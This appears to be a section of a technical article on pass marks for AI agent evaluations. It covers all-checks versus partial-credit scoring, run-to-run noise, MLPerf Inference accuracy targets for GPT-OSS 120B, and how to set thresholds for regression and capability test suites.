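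### All checks, partial credit or the full score

Requiring an agent to pass every check suits work that a single fault can spoil. In Liu and colleagues' accounting tasks, for example, a one-cent discrepancy is a failure. The result is also easy to explain to whoever decides whether to use the agent.

This rule's stability depends on the number of checks and how good the agent is. The table assumes that the checks are independent.

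| Chance of passing each check | Passes all 4 | Two runs disagree | Passes all 60 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 45% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 8% | 54.7% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 1% | 94.2% | 11% |

If a task requires passing all 60 checks, an agent that passes each one 90% of the time almost never passes the task, so its runs nearly always agree. When it improves to 99% per check, it passes the task about half the time, so its runs often disagree. Less repeatable results after an upgrade may therefore mean that the agent has improved.

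Partial credit shows the improvement much earlier. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, and a developer can use score differences to decide what to fix next.

But scoring by the share of checks passed can reward the wrong behaviour. In the refund task, an agent that does nothing passes one check of four, because it leaves the rest of the database unchanged. An agent that makes the mistaken $100 refund described earlier passes two, so it scores higher, although the shop would rather it had done nothing. Anthropic also describes hybrid scoring, which can avoid this. The refund grader could require the three checks on the refund itself and give partial credit only for the message to the customer.

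Two evaluators can also disagree because one accepts partial credit and the other doesn't. When Sediqin and colleagues regraded saved results, 210 outcomes conflicted with the benchmark's record. In 165 of these, the benchmark had given a partial score and the new rule required a full pass, so neither grader had made a mistake.

The third option is to report the score itself, without a pass mark. This keeps more information and usually reduces noise. Suppose there are 100 tasks like the one in the first example, with a mean score of 0.78 and a pass mark of 0.75. The standard deviation between runs is 4.5 points for the pass rate and 0.5 points for the average score, on a scale of 100. Raising the mean to 0.80 lifts the pass rate by 11.6 points, or 2.6 standard deviations. It lifts the average score by only 2 points, but that is 4 standard deviations, so the average score gives clearer evidence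 of the improvement.

An average doesn't show whether any of the work was good enough to use. An agent that scores 0.78 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on 78% of tasks and 0 on the rest. In Claw-Eval's dialogues, Nemotron 3 Super averaged 56.2 out of 100, but there was no dialogue it passed in all three trials.

Decisions such as whether to release an agent are hard to make without a pass mark fixed in advance, and that mark should be based on what users can accept. Publishing the individual scores beside the verdict takes little effort and lets readers apply a different mark. The evaluator can also report the pass rate at marks slightly above and below the chosen one. If the conclusion changes between marks of 0.70 and 0.80, readers should treat it as uncertain.

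### Accuracy targets for a whole machine

Pass marks can also apply to a whole system. MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast machines run published AI models. A hardware maker can gain speed by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, but this can make the answers worse, so MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy. Machines using a four-bit format posted large gains in speed, but their results still had to meet the accuracy thresholds (AIwire, 2025).

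In version 6.0, MLCommons added GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. A machine running it has to reach three targets. The last column converts each target into a number of correct answers, based on the usual size of each test.

| Test | Repeats of each problem | Target | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% | 199 of 240 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 74.95% | 742 of 990 |
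| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% | 2,680 of 3,165 |

Rounding the pass mark can still change the result. A score of 199/240 is about 82.917%, so a program that compares unrounded scores with 82.92% would reject a machine with 199 correct answers. The same is true of the other two tests.

The accuracy tests use hard problems and a high reasoning effort, while the speed test uses low-effort summaries of medical articles. A machine could therefore give good answers in one mode and poor ones in the other, so MLCommons repeats GPQA-Diamond in the speed-test mode. It leaves out the other two accuracy tests to save computing time. It also requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference system's, to stop a machine from gaining speed by shortening its output.

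### How often an equivalent machine would fail

The failure rate depends on the gap between a target and the score a correctly working machine normally gets. MLCommons' announcement says the team ran the tests several times to find a reliable threshold, but it doesn't include the reference scores, a tolerance or a rule for repeating a failed test.

Earlier MLPerf targets were more explicit. Dell Technologies lists a version 2.1 target of 75.70% for ResNet50, an image-recognition model, which is 99% of the reference accuracy of 76.46%. The new targets all match whole numbers of correct answers, so they may be scores from an actual run with nothing subtracted.

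OpenAI's own results can't fill the gap. SemiAnalysis lists them as 95.8% on AIME 2024 and 80.1% on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort, well above MLPerf's targets. MLPerf's limit of 32,768 tokens per answer may explain some of the difference, and its software and prompts may also differ from OpenAI's.

We can still estimate the chance of failure for several possible gaps. The estimates below assume that the three tests are independent and that the variance between runs is half what it would be if every problem in a test were equally hard. The variance is lower because a model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on AIME, 1.0 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench.

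| Machine's true average | Passes AIME | Passes GPQA-Diamond | Passes LiveCodeBench | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at each target | 50% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Each target is 99% of the average | 69% | 78% | 97% | 47% |
| 3 points above each target | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 3% |

If the targets are the reference machine's own averages, an identical machine would fail seven times in eight. With the old 1% tolerance, it would still fail about half the time, and with targets set 3 points below the averages, it would rarely fail. AIME causes most of the remaining failures, because it has only 30 problems and its score is noisy even after eight repeats. An image classifier needs a smaller tolerance, because it doesn't sample its answers and gives almost the same result every time.

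Allowing a second attempt would reduce the 47% to about 22%. But it would also help machines that are slightly worse than the reference, and a maker could keep trying until it had a lucky run. It is fairer to set the number of runs in advance and combine all the results. MLCommons (2026) also does this to handle noise in its training benchmark for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, requiring ten runs of each configuration.

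### MLPerf's agentic benchmark

In July 2026, MLCommons added a benchmark for machines that run AI agents. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes more than 900 recorded conversations from business and programming tasks, with more than 30,000 requests to the model. The benchmark uses two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and compares a machine's total output with the speed each user experiences.

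Xu says the benchmark enforces accuracy "at three levels" so that a machine can't do well by cutting answers short, but doesn't name the levels or give their pass marks. MLCommons says that MLPerf Endpoints, the framework the benchmark belongs to, has quality targets, but gives no figures either. Without the pass marks and the number of repeats, nobody outside the project can estimate how often an equivalent machine would fail. If the rule graded each of 900 conversations once as right or wrong, chance alone could give the score a standard deviation of up to 1.7 percentage points.

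Benchmarks like this one measure only the system that serves the model, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains, so even a demanding accuracy rule wouldn't make it a test of whether agents succeed.

### Regression and capability suites

The right pass mark for an agent's own test suite depends on the suite's purpose. A regression suite, which contains tasks the agent has already mastered, should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Results on such tasks rarely change between runs, so a failure is worth investigating.

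A capability suite contains tasks that the agent can't yet do reliably. Anthropic recommends starting with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. Many tasks will pass on one run and fail on another, but the total over enough tasks can still show progress. The suite needs a pass mark only if someone has to make a decision from it, and demanding 100% at the start would produce a long series of failures.

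A pass mark of "nearly 100%" has to allow for chance. If a regression suite has 50 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, it will pass all 50 in only 61% of runs, so a pass mark of 50 would raise a false alarm in the other 39%. Lowering the mark to 48 reduces false alarms to 1.4% of runs, and the suite would still detect a drop to a 90% success rate on every task about nine times in ten.

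But a mark of 48 would usually miss a change that breaks one task completely, because the other 49 would have at most one failure in 91% of runs. Developers can find such faults by rerunning each failed task and investigating if it fails again. A completely broken task always fails twice, while 50 healthy tasks would cause a false alarm in only about 0.5% of runs. This method is poor at finding partial damage, since a task whose success rate has fallen to 70% fails twice only 9% of the time. Developers should therefore also keep the first-attempt results, so that they can see a gradual decline over many runs.

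A developer needs evidence that the agent has mastered a task before moving it from the capability suite to the regression suite, and a few passes in a row are weak evidence. An agent with an 80% success rate passes five times in a row about a third of the time, and if the task then moves to the regression suite, the agent will fail it in one run out of five on average. Twenty passes in a row support a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 passes in a row, so for most tasks a developer will have to rely on results collected over many releases.

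Leaving mastered tasks in the capability suite also makes progress harder to see. As the pass rate approaches 100%, only the hardest tasks can still show improvement, so a much better agent may score only a few points higher. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests, which allowed one attempt at each coding problem, didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests, which showed the improvement much more clearly.
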